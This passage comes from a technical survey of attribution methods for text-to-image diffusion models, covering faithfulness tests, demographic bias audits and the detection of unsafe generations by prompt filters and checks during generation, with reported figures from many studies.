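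Wiegreffe and Pinter's first check applies directly to image generators. If skipping cross-attention late in denoising does not change the picture, maps from those steps cannot explain the picture, however sharp they are.

### Masking the most-attended tokens

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether attention sinks, the tokens that receive the most attention, are necessary for a good picture. They used Stable Diffusion 3 and 553 prompts, with the same seed before and after each change. At every denoising step, they found the most-attended token in each head and lowered its match scores enough to make its weight practically zero.

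The two outcome measures were CLIP-T and LPIPS. CLIP-T scores how well the picture matches the prompt, and changes smaller than 0.002 were treated as negligible. LPIPS uses a vision network to measure how different two pictures look, and identical pictures score 0.

| Masked in each head | Change in CLIP-T | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 | 0.189 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | 0.242 |
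| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 | 0.314 |

The pictures changed visibly but matched their prompts as well as before. A check in which a separate model answered questions about the pictures' content also showed no loss. In another comparison, on 64 prompts, masking the top token across all heads gave an LPIPS of 0.347, about 6.5 times the 0.053 from masking a random token. Masking five tokens gave 0.436 for the top tokens and 0.104 for random ones.

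Whether high attention marks an important token therefore depends on the outcome measured. Masking high-attention tokens changes the picture much more than masking random ones, but the picture still matches the prompt, at least in the layers tested. Masking ten or more did lower an automatic measure of human preference more than random masking did, but CLIP-T remained stable.

The comparison with random tokens matches the number of tokens masked but not the amount of attention removed. The top token received about 9.5% of a head's attention in layer 12. If the random tokens came from the model's whole sequence of about 4,400, an average one would have received about 0.02%, so it is unsurprising that masking the top token caused a much larger change. A stricter control would remove the same total attention from many less-attended tokens.

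This is not a direct test of word maps either. Nearly all the top tokens were text tokens, but Wu and Summa did not determine whether they were words, padding or markers. CLIP-T could also miss subtle errors, such as a colour on the wrong object.

Qwen-Image shows more clearly that tokens can receive a lot of attention even when their content has little effect on the picture. On short prompts, its template tokens receive most of the attention that image patches give to text. Li and colleagues averaged these tokens' encoded vectors over 100 prompts, then replaced the original vectors with the average in 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new pictures and the originals was 0.99, and the mean was 0.93 because a few pictures changed much more. The model uses these positions during denoising, but the picture rarely depends on the prompt-specific content they hold at the start.

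Attention also concentrates in different places in different models. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that attention in the diffusion models they studied, including FLUX.1, concentrates near the boundary between text and image tokens and at the corners of the image. In Infinity-2B, an autoregressive generator, it concentrates on the first token. Wu and Summa's results may therefore not hold for other model designs.

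### Removing the highest-ranked words

A deletion test removes inputs in order of credit, highest first, and measures how quickly the output changes. An insertion test starts from an empty or neutral input and restores the inputs in the same order. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) uses both tests on vision-language models. It treats their results as evidence of faithfulness and overlap with human-drawn masks as evidence of plausibility.

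For an image generator, the inputs would be the words of the prompt. Suppose removing the highest-ranked word lowers similarity to the original picture to 0.60, while removing a random word from the same prompt lowers it to 0.80 on average. A gap like this over many prompts and seeds would show that the ranking contains information about the words' effects. But a rule that always ranks nouns above other words would probably beat random order too, without using anything from inside the generator. A useful attribution method should also beat simple rules based on word type or position.

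Tests of this kind on image generators give modest results. Kong and colleagues found that neither conditional information nor attention is a good predictor of the effect of deleting a word. Yadeta's combination of attention and gradients scored better on insertion and deletion than two earlier methods, but that doesn't show how well any of the three predicts a word's effect. A stricter test could use the tokens that Kaplan and colleagues found to be dispensable, since a faithful map of the denoiser's inputs should give them little credit.

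The result also depends on how the tester removes a word. Sarpong and Commey emphasise that every attribution method must define what it means for an input to be absent. A broken phrase, a vector of zeros or clean padding in the middle of a prompt may be unlike anything the image generator saw in training, and the picture may change for that reason alone. *Evidence Recomposition* limits this problem by concentrating on small removals. For prompts, testers could remove one phrase at a time and repair the grammar.

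Another approach from work on classifiers is to retrain the model on inputs with the highest-ranked features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Retraining a large image generator would take an enormous amount of compute. It would also test a new model, which might have learned to get the same information from other words.

A high-ranked word can also fail the deletion test because a related word makes up for its absence, as with "surfer" and "sunset". A tester should remove such words together before rejecting the attribution.

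### Randomising the model's weights

If an attribution reflects what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two versions of this check from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues. One randomises the weights, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the attribution maps before and after. The other trains a model on the same data with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a normally trained model. Some popular methods for explaining classifiers, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the labels.

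Some attribution maps for image classifiers still change little when the model's layers are randomised. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from the SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised. The result also depends on how the maps are compared. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a built-in attribution map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

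Two heat maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they have different brightest patches. For example, a map with values of 5, 6, 5 and 4 on four patches and a map with values of 5, 4, 5 and 6 have a cosine similarity of 98/102, or about 0.96, although the brightest patch in each is the darkest in the other. The similarity is high because all the values are positive and close together. Heat maps are often smooth and positive, so a rank correlation or the overlap of the brightest areas is a better measure.

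Similarity between maps can also come from the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that maps from two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, kept similar edges after randomisation (a correlation of about 0.86) but ranked pixels quite differently. Both methods divide the image into regions before querying the model, so the borders of those regions remained in the maps.

No one appears to have published a weight-randomisation test of word maps from a text-to-image generator. A fully randomised denoiser produces no recognisable picture to map, so a tester could add noise to a finished picture, as Kong and colleagues do, and compute maps for that same noisy picture with both the normal and the randomised model.

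Randomising only the matrix that turns text vectors into keys would be a more specific test. Patches on the same object have similar queries, so they would probably still give similar weights to a given token. The map for "umbrella" might keep the umbrella's outline but turn dark inside it, or it might highlight the sky. Even without randomisation, the map for "chair" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 could follow the outline of an object that was not a chair. Comparing edges would miss this, so the tester should check whether the map still highlights the same object.

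Passing the randomisation test rules out maps that depend only on the picture. It doesn't show that the map uses the model's weights correctly, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass easily. Results can also differ between tests. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods did well when inputs were removed, but their maps barely changed after randomisation (cosine similarity of almost 1), so the researchers treated the good results with caution.

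### Editing the text's input to one region

Deleting a word shows its total effect but doesn't test where a heat map places it. In a cross-attention model, a tester can change what a word contributes to some patches and not to others:

1. Generate a picture and save the map for "red".
2. Generate again from the same seed. In the brightest region of the map, replace the value vector for "red" with the one for a neutral word.
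3. Repeat the second step with an equally large region where the map is dark.
4. Measure how much the picture changes inside and outside each edited region.

If the map correctly shows where the word acts, editing the bright region should change the picture more than editing the dark one, and the change should fall mostly within the bright region. Trusca and colleagues made a related edit by blocking adjectives outside the areas of their nouns, but they tested whether attributes ended up on the right objects, not whether the maps predicted where the picture would change.

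A change outside the highlighted region doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because self-attention or joint attention can carry the effect from an edited patch to others. Measuring the change after one layer or one denoising step, as well as in the finished picture, would help distinguish the patches the word affects directly from those its effect spreads to.

A successful edit can also miss some of the word's influence, because it changes only the vector at the position of "red", and the encoder may have copied information about the color into the vectors for "umbrella" or the end token. To include those effects, the tester would have to encode the prompt without "red" and use all the resulting vectors in the chosen region.

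Replacing a token's value vector is safer than setting its attention weight to zero, because zeroing a weight makes softmax raise all the others. If "red" has a weight of 0.01, removing it raises the others by only about 1%. If the start token has a weight of 0.92, removing it multiplies every other weight by 12.5, and that increase may itself change the picture. Wu and Summa also replaced the value vectors of the most-attended tokens without changing the weights, and again found no measurable loss in how well pictures matched their prompts.

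### Repeating across seeds

Changing the seed moves the umbrella, so a faithful map should move with it. Comparing maps pixel by pixel would wrongly penalise this movement. It makes more sense to compare summaries, such as each word's rank or the share of its map that falls on the object. If "red" ranks first for one seed and last for the next, an auditor needs to check whether its effect on the picture varies just as much, which can be done using a deletion test on each seed.

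For methods that use random sampling, the auditor should also repeat the calculation on the same picture. Conditional information depends on random noise draws, and a SMILE score depends on which edited prompts the method samples. If scores vary as much between repeats as between words, the ranking of words is not reliable.

The training seed also matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of their classifiers with different seeds to measure how much attention normally varies. Attention was surprisingly stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights were less remarkable in that group. Most auditors couldn't afford to train eight large image generators, but the developer of a small model could train eight copies of it.

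A dependable summary must be stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong, as in Dehghani's tests on image editors. A map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable, even when the relevant object was elsewhere. One method that Nishankar and colleagues tested, which multiplies attention through the layers, was consistently stable but poor at locating objects.

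### Comparing the methods

The table lists the main families of methods. The computing requirements are for a six-word prompt and a picture made in 50 steps, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Best evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention maps (DAAM) | Which patches attended to this token? | Attention weights during generation | Almost none | Copying weights preserves layout; correlation of 0.24 with the effect of deleting a word |
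| Concept maps (ConceptAttention) | Where does the model represent this concept? | Internal vectors | Small addition to a normal run | None for prompt words, because the concepts cannot affect the picture |
| Conditional information | How much does the word change the noise predictions? | Noise predictions for a chosen noisy image | 700 forward passes | Correlation of 0.34 with the effect of deleting a word |
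| Gradients and relevance propagation | Which tokens raised a chosen score? | Gradients | 50 to 5,000 backward passes per score | Better insertion and deletion scores than two earlier methods, for one gradient-based method |
| B-cos relevance | What share did each token contribute? | A specially trained model | One long backward pass, plus training | Close reconstruction of one picture from the contributions |
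| Deleting a word and regenerating | What changes without this word? | Prompts and pictures | One new picture per word and seed | Measures the effect directly, if harmless edits change less |
| Linear model of many edits (SMILE) | How much does each word change the picture on average? | Prompts and pictures | About 60 pictures | Reproduces up to 72% of the variation in its main test on image editors |

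The evidence in the last column comes from different models and tasks, so it cannot be used to rank the methods. The two correlations come from the same experiment, but they are too close to show which method is better. Deletion is the best-justified measure of cause, but it is slow and does not map where the word affected the image.

A learned combination of attention weights might give better predictions with little computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* tests this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers blocked the model's access to different image regions and measured how much the probability of its answer fell. They then trained a small linear model to predict these drops from the attention weights in every layer and head.

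On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the plain average of the attention weights scored 0.40 for predicting the effects, not far above the 0.31 for random scores. The learned combination scored 0.72, about the same as the best relevance propagation method (0.71), and was roughly 100 times faster. The attention weights therefore contained much more information about cause than their average did. DAAM also gives every head and layer equal weight, so learning the weights might improve word maps too. Training on an image generator would require regenerating many pictures with words deleted, and the learned weights would have to be tested again for each model.

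## Using attributions in bias audits

In an ordinary bias audit, which doesn't use attribution, the auditor chooses a prompt that specifies no gender or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a doctor", and generates many images from different seeds. The auditor then counts how many of the people look male, female, white and so on, and compares the counts with a stated benchmark.

If 90 of 100 generated doctors look male, the model's underlying share might be somewhat higher or lower, because the images are only a sample of what it could draw. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 83% to 94%. If 360 of 400 look male, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. Neither range accounts for errors in judging the images or for the effect of wording the prompt differently.

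### Choosing the benchmark

Whether 90% counts as bias depends on the benchmark. It is far above an even split and well above the real share in a country where 55% of doctors are men. It is not clearly above the share in a country where 85% are men, because 85% lies inside the interval. An even split might suit a publisher of children's books, while employment figures might suit a news site that illustrates today's workforce. The auditor cannot choose the benchmark from the images, so they should state and justify their choice before counting.

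In *GradBias*, D’Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024) treat any departure from an even split as bias. Their score is 1 + Σ p log p / log K, where p is each group's share and K is the number of groups. An even split scores 0, a set of images with only one group scores 1, and the invented 90:10 split scores 0.53.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) also uses an even split, with 50 images for each of 30 professions. It reports strong gender bias and no clear winner among the four models. Testing all 120 combinations of model and profession at the usual 5% threshold would flag about six by chance even if every model were perfectly balanced, so an auditor has to allow for these false positives.

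*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US employment figures for 20 occupations. Women make up 48% of scientists in the employment figures but 1% to 18% in the images. On average, the share of women in the images was 27 percentage points too low in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 31 points too low in SDXL. Despite the paper's title, the gap was smallest in the newest of these three models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, at 20 points.

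The measured gap between images and employment figures can depend heavily on which jobs a title covers. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in the images, compared with 46% in the employment figures. The 46% is an average of two jobs, janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% female, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% female. The gap is between 9 and 21 points if the images show janitors, and between 69 and 81 points if they show maids.

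*BAFIS* (2026) reports no overall increase in bias relative to German employment statistics. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models it tested had a smaller male skew than the workforce. *BAFIS* also covers other models, including FLUX.1 [dev] and DALL·E 3, so the choice of country alone doesn't explain the difference from the US comparison.

### From the first audits to current models

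Audits of this kind began soon after Stable Diffusion's release. PetaPixel's *New Tool Allows Users to See Bias in AI Image Generators* (2022) describes a browser tool by Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, that let anyone combine professions with adjectives. The tool showed a "self-confident cook" as a man and a "compassionate cook" as a woman.

Bianchi and colleagues released one of the founding studies at about the same time. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reports their finding that prompts about occupations and traits produced images that amplified existing gender and racial disparities. Explicitly asking for the opposite of a stereotype had little effect.

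Balestrio audited the January 2026 versions of two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana). He generated 400 images per model for each of four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, all ending in "photorealistic". The table shows the share of people in the images whom a face-analysis program classified as men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
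|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 70.6% of the people in GPT's images were men, and 93.7% of those in Gemini's were women. Pooling the two models would give 61.5% women, a mild skew that describes neither model. GPT's share of men fell from 99.2% on one prompt to 27.5% on another, a drop too large to be chance with 400 images per prompt. An audit that used only one of these prompts would have missed that change. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

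### Judging people by their appearance

The people in generated images don't exist, so an audit can classify them only by how they look. Balestrio's program has two gender categories and none for people whose appearance is ambiguous. He describes its labels as consistent proxies rather than facts about anyone.

Labels for ethnicity are harder to defend. The program classified about 96% of the people from each model as white, but Balestrio's measurements of skin tone differed between the two models. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), GPT's averages were around 3.5, while Gemini's ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 depending on the prompt. Some of that gap may come from make-up, because many of the women in Gemini's images wore blush, which the measurement counts as skin colour.

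D'Incà and colleagues had several models label images from SDXL and compared the labels with those of FairFace, a classifier trained on faces. The best model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, agreed with FairFace on gender in 93% of cases, on age in 72% and on race in 56%. CLIP agreed on gender in 91% of cases but on race in only 36%. FairFace also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with it rather than accuracy.

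High accuracy can also hide large errors about the smaller group. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, found that CLIP's "female" label had a precision of 0.36 on generated images, meaning that nearly two thirds of the images given that label were mislabelled. If the same were true of the ten images labelled female in the invented audit, only about four would show women. Provided CLIP had missed no women, about 96 images would show men, and CLIP would still have labelled about 94 of the 100 images correctly. An auditor should therefore check by hand all the images given the rarer label and a random sample of the others.

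### Which word shifts the count

A count shows that a prompt gives skewed images but not which word is responsible. Lin and colleagues tried to identify the word by replacing one word at a time with substitutes from a masked language model, which fills gaps in sentences. They then generated new images and counted again.

In images generated from the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital", 16% of the people looked female. When Lin and colleagues replaced "doctor", the share rose to 53%. But the result depends on the substitutes. One was "a female doctor", which adds the attribute under study, so an increase in women in those images would be little evidence of the effect of the word it replaced.

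For a prompt about a CEO, every one-word score was zero. The words may still have influence, since two words can each make up for the other's absence. The skew could also come from the model's default way of drawing a person, which no single word controls.

D’Incà and colleagues developed a faster method, GradBias, which uses gradients instead of new images for every word:

1. Generate an image and ask a vision-language model about it, for example whether the person is male or female.
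2. Calculate how strongly the answer depends on each token's text vector.
3. Take the absolute value of each gradient and average over the denoising steps.
4. Rank the words by their scores.

They tested the ranking against real changes in the counts. For 391 captions, they removed one word at a time, generated ten images and noted which word's removal changed the distribution most. The table shows how often each method ranked that word first.

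| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 36.4% | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| Best guess by a language or vision-language model | 39.1% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| GradBias | 48.7% | 48.0% | 44.3% |

GradBias beat chance by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the word it ranked highest was wrong more than half the time. It outperformed a model that guessed from the prompt, in some cases with the images as well, by as little as three points.

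The reference is unreliable, which may make GradBias look worse than it is. If a model draws men and women equally often, two independent sets of ten images will differ by at least 30 percentage points about a quarter of the time, so a word can come top by luck. The scores also don't distinguish a word that adds men from one that adds women, because they use absolute values. An auditor could use GradBias to choose which words to test first, then remove those words and count many more images.

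*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a search for occupation prompts that give especially skewed images. It scores each word by comparing the skew of prompts that contain the word with the skew of those that don't. The search increased bias mainly by introducing new male-biased words rather than repeating ones already in ordinary prompts. An audit that uses a fixed template such as "a photo of a doctor" would miss these new words. The word scores are only correlations, so a word can get credit for the effect of other words that tend to appear with it.

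### Does redundancy predict what the model will draw?

In DiffusionPID, redundancy is an estimate of the information that two words both provide about an image. Zawar and colleagues used it to look for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wrote two prompts for each of 188 occupations, such as "Male Doctor" and "Female Doctor", and calculated the redundancy between the gender word and the occupation, scaled from 0 to 1 over the dataset.

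| Occupation | Redundancy with "male" | Redundancy with "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The scores match familiar stereotypes. Zawar and colleagues hypothesise that the model is biased towards whichever gender has much higher redundancy with an occupation. They also interpret the lower average score for "female" as a bias against drawing women in any occupation.

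But every prompt in the experiment names a gender, so the results do not show what the model draws for "doctor" alone. A score of 0.871 does not mean that 87% of the doctors it draws will be men, and the scores for judges do not show that it draws men and women equally often. Because every image uses the same seed, a score could also reflect a chance detail in one picture. If the male doctor wore a stethoscope and the female doctor did not, the word "doctor" would probably carry more information about the first picture.

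DiffusionPID's reliance on BERT's word probabilities also affects these scores. Zawar and colleagues could easily test the scores directly by generating 100 images for each of the 188 occupations, with no gender word in the prompt, and checking whether the difference in redundancy predicts the share of men in the images. Until someone does this, redundancy is at most a reason to audit an occupation.

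### Bias in the surroundings

Even if an audit counts equal numbers of men and women in generated images, their surroundings may differ. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, used DAAM's attention maps to study this in three versions of Stable Diffusion. For each caption containing "person" or "people", they made versions with "woman" and "man", then generated an image from each of the three prompts using the same seed. An object detector then outlined the objects in each image.

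Wu and colleagues sorted the objects by whether the prompt mentions them and whether the attention mask of any prompt word covers enough of them. For example, the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime" mentions neither a basket nor grass. The mask for "picnic" covers the basket, but no word's mask covers the grass.

Objects that the prompt didn't mention appeared at different rates for women and men in every dataset, but mentioned objects showed no significant difference in most datasets. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 and one set of captions, 97% of the ties came from the masculine prompts, while 91% of the dresses and 73% of the children came from the feminine ones. Sample size may explain some of the contrast between mentioned and unmentioned objects, because mentioned objects without a matching mask were rare, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

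The attention maps contributed less to this finding than the design suggests. Unmentioned objects differed by gender whether or not a word's mask covered them. The useful distinction was therefore whether the prompt mentions an object, which an auditor can determine with just the prompt and an object detector. The detector also needs checking. In a sample of 100 images covering 346 prompt nouns, it reported only eight that people couldn't see, but it missed others that they could, including "woman" ten times.

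D'Incà and colleagues found details that the prompts had not specified, without using attention maps. In their method, OpenBias, a language model reads a caption and proposes what to count, and a vision-language model answers questions about each image. SDXL often put an Apple logo on laptops. For "Small child hurrying toward a bus on a dirt road", it tended to draw a Black child, although the caption did not mention race. The method can find associations that nobody listed in advance, but it gives the same majority answer as people only 67% of the time.

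### When no word names the default

If a model draws a man for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", a map of the prompt's words doesn't explain why. The prompt has no word for "male", and while the map for "doctor" can highlight the man's face, it would highlight a woman's face too.

Replacing words helps only if the auditor has a neutral starting point. Suppose GPT Image 1.5 had produced the invented figure of 90% male doctors. The word "doctor" would then raise the share of men by 62.5 percentage points compared with Balestrio's result for "someone", but lower it by about nine points compared with his result for "a human being". The same word could look strongly biased towards men or slightly biased towards women, depending on which "neutral" phrase replaces it.

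The masculine default comes from more than one part of the model. Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes neutral prompts closer to masculine ones than to feminine ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.931 and 0.909. In version 2.0 the gap almost disappears (0.982 and 0.980), yet the images from neutral prompts still look more like the masculine ones, with similarities of 0.581 and 0.545 on one image measure. The denoiser must either magnify the small difference in the text encodings or add a default of its own. A word map credits the result to the word "person" in both cases.

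Instructions outside the user's prompt can override the default. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers and as American founding fathers. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Users also reported that Gemini added ethnicities to their prompts before passing them to the image model.

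If a user asks for "a German soldier in 1943" and a hidden instruction adds "Asian", a word map of the user's prompt cannot show the cause. A map of the final prompt might highlight the soldier under "Asian", but reading the final prompt is an easier way to find the added word. An audit that gives high scores for an even mix of ethnicities would miss the problem and score these images well.

The effects of diversity instructions still vary by model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports a pilot study of five occupations in which these instructions made images from Imagen 4 and SDXL Turbo much more diverse but changed those from DALL·E 3 little. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform group with another.

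### Corrections that changed the counts

If an attribution identifies a real cause of bias, acting on that cause should change the demographic counts. *BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method computes attention maps for a profession and for a demographic concept that the prompt doesn't mention, then measures how much their brightest regions overlap. During generation, it adjusts the latent at every step to reduce that overlap.

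They generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations and compared the method with others that don't use the maps, such as Fair Diffusion, which varies the demographic instructions in the prompt. The gap in the table is the difference between the shares of men and women, so 90 men and 10 women would give 0.80.

| Method | Gender gap | Overlap of gender and profession maps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.59 | 0.363 |
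| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| H-Space (edits internal features) | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Fair Diffusion with BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 |

Fair Diffusion removed most of the gap while the overlap rose. BiasMap reduced the overlap by 41% but left most of the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced counts can hide a bias inside the model, and they acknowledge that BiasMap cannot guarantee balanced counts.

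A simpler explanation is that the overlap doesn't measure bias. All the prompts asked for "a photo of the face of" someone, and even a fair model would show both gender and profession in the face. Some overlap would also occur by chance. If each mask covers 30% of the image, as the method's threshold setting suggests, two randomly placed masks would have an average overlap of about 0.18, not far below BiasMap's 0.215.

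BiasMap reduced the racial gap from 0.82 to 0.38, a much larger change. However, the labels came from CLIP, which agreed with FairFace on race in only 36% of the images that D'Incà and colleagues tested. Adding BiasMap to another correction method, ITI-GEN, only reduced the racial gap from 0.58 to 0.57.

The strongest result comes from editing the words' vectors. Li, Chang and Chen (2026), in *How Bias Binds*, studied prompts in which the context carries a gender association, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They compare each context word's vector with average vectors for "male" and "female". They then subtract the part that points in a gender direction:

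c* = c − (c·s / s·s) s

Here c is the word's vector and s is the gender direction. If c is (3, 4) and s is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component along s. At each denoising step, the method checks whether the latent leans towards one gender and, if so, adds back some of the opposite gender's component.

On prompts with such contexts, the average disparity in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.69 to 0.04, where 0 means no measured disparity. The match between image and prompt barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. Two earlier correction methods left disparities of 0.61 and 0.73 on the same prompts. A third also reached 0.04, but its match between image and prompt fell to 0.45.

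Counts of 200 images per occupation supported this correction. They are only partial evidence that the word scores are accurate, because the method also monitors the latent and corrects it at every step, so it could produce an equal gender split even if the initial scores had identified the wrong words. CLIP supplied both the text vectors that the method edits and the gender labels for the count, so human labels would be a more independent test.

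## Reviewing harmful images and suspected copying

Reviewers auditing for bias tally results across hundreds of images, but many reviews start with a single image that a user reports as violent or sexual, or that an artist says copies their work. When an image is reported as violent or sexual, the reviewer wants to know what led to it and why no check stopped it. To investigate a copying complaint, the reviewer has to examine the training images as well as the prompt.

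### Where safety checks sit

A service can check the prompt before generation, the denoiser's internal state during generation, or the finished image. Checking the prompt takes almost no compute but covers only the wording. To check the image itself, the service has to run the whole generation first. Checking the internal state lets the service stop a run early, though *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that heavy noise in the early steps obscures the content.

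Prompt checks work well only on some kinds of prompts. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety on three collections of unsafe prompts. The filter was 94.7% accurate on prompts from the forum 4chan, but 57.0% accurate on I2P, a standard research collection, and 53.5% on prompts from the website Lexica. To catch 95% of the unsafe I2P prompts, it would also have had to flag 99.5% of safe prompts.

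Harmful pictures can also come from harmless-looking words. *What Concepts Lie Within?* describes prompts in which each word is ambiguous and only the combination is risky. Word scores are hard to interpret for such prompts. If the harm needs all the words, deleting any one of them removes it, so every word gets full credit. Single deletions also miss the effect of words that can stand in for each other, because the harm remains when only one is removed. A reviewer would therefore have to delete words in groups, after checking whether the system had rewritten the prompt out of view. Word scores are most useful when one explicit word caused the picture, because the provider then knows which term the filter missed.

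### Looking for a concept nobody typed

A reviewer can also search the generator's internal state for the harmful concept itself. ConceptAttention could map the concept "weapon" this way, and safety researchers have built similar tools for U-Nets. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) optimises a text vector for a harmful concept, uses the vector's cross-attention map to find the concept in the noisy latent, and adjusts the guidance to suppress it. A map from a single denoising step can be enough for detection.

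*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reverses the usual roles in cross-attention by using words for unsafe concepts as queries. It matches them against the image features using the generator's attention parameters. A small trained classifier then decides whether the picture is unsafe, usually within the first ten steps. Wukong encodes the concept words without padding, which is sensible for Stable Diffusion 1, where padding can outweigh the words. For diffusion transformers, *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) marks patches whose internal vectors resemble stored unsafe examples, then restricts the information that flows from them.

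Like ConceptAttention's maps, these can show where a concept appeared and how early, but not which word introduced it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared checks on prompts with checks during generation. Their own method, CSTI, takes advantage of the fact that guidance already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt. It subtracts the internal activations of one middle layer:

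D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, CSTI computes the average and root mean square of each channel of D over the whole image, then feeds the results to a linear classifier. For each generator and type of harm, the researchers fitted a classifier on 144 examples of the harmful concept and 256 harmless ones. They used another 200 harmless prompts to set the threshold, and CSTI stops a generation if at most 14 of those 200 scored at least as high.

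The table compares seven methods. The detection columns give the share of unsafe prompts each method catches, averaged over nudity and violence, when it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary prompts. The false-alarm columns come from a separate test with 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones.

| Method | What it reads | Detected, SD 1.4 | Detected, SD 3.5 Medium | False alarms, SD 1.4 | False alarms, SD 3.5 Medium |
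|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW text classifier | prompt | 25.0% | 25.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Latent Guard | encoded prompt | 40.3% | 42.8% | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GuardT2I | encoded prompt | 40.0% | 41.8% | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| IGD (from *Seeing It Before It Happens*) | predicted noise | 90.8% | 75.9% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Wukong | early image features | 84.2% | 77.6% | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Detect-and-Guide | concept attention map | 49.3% | 60.0% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
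| CSTI | effect of the prompt on one layer | 94.9% | 92.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |

Checks during generation, except Detect-and-Guide, caught far more unsafe prompts than prompt filters did. Detect-and-Guide's concept maps raised few false alarms but missed 40% to 51% of the unsafe prompts, so an empty concept map is weak evidence that a picture is safe. The comparison leaves out checks on finished images, which have the most information available. It also counts unsafe prompts rather than unsafe pictures, and CSTI is designed to flag a risky prompt even if the picture would have been harmless.

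Stopping at step 15 saved 61% to 72% of the generation time, depending on the model. A single reading at step 5 caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violence prompts.

A 5% false-alarm rate is still high for a busy service. If 100 of 100,000 requests are unsafe, CSTI would catch about 95 of them but also stop about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A reviewer who gets an alarm learns little about its cause, because CSTI averages over all positions in the image and doesn't score individual words.

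### Features a reviewer can inspect

A reviewer can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, and the reviewer can check this by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a dictionary of 18,432 features for one that detects nudity in SANA-Sprint, a fast diffusion transformer. They chose the feature that best separated nude from non-nude images in a labelled set of 77, then tested it on 118 new images, 35 of which showed nudity. The feature scored a random nude image higher than a random non-nude one 98% of the time. The non-nude test images included 40 difficult cases, such as people in swimwear or sports clothing. The feature also produces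 a 32-by-32 map of where it responds. Xu and colleagues set no threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with CSTI's. They call the experiment a controlled demonstration, not a validated moderation system.

A dictionary can also lack a feature for the harm in question. One of Xu and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced the model's internal vectors almost perfectly while using only 1.5% of its features. The model may therefore represent violence even if a reviewer finds no feature for it.

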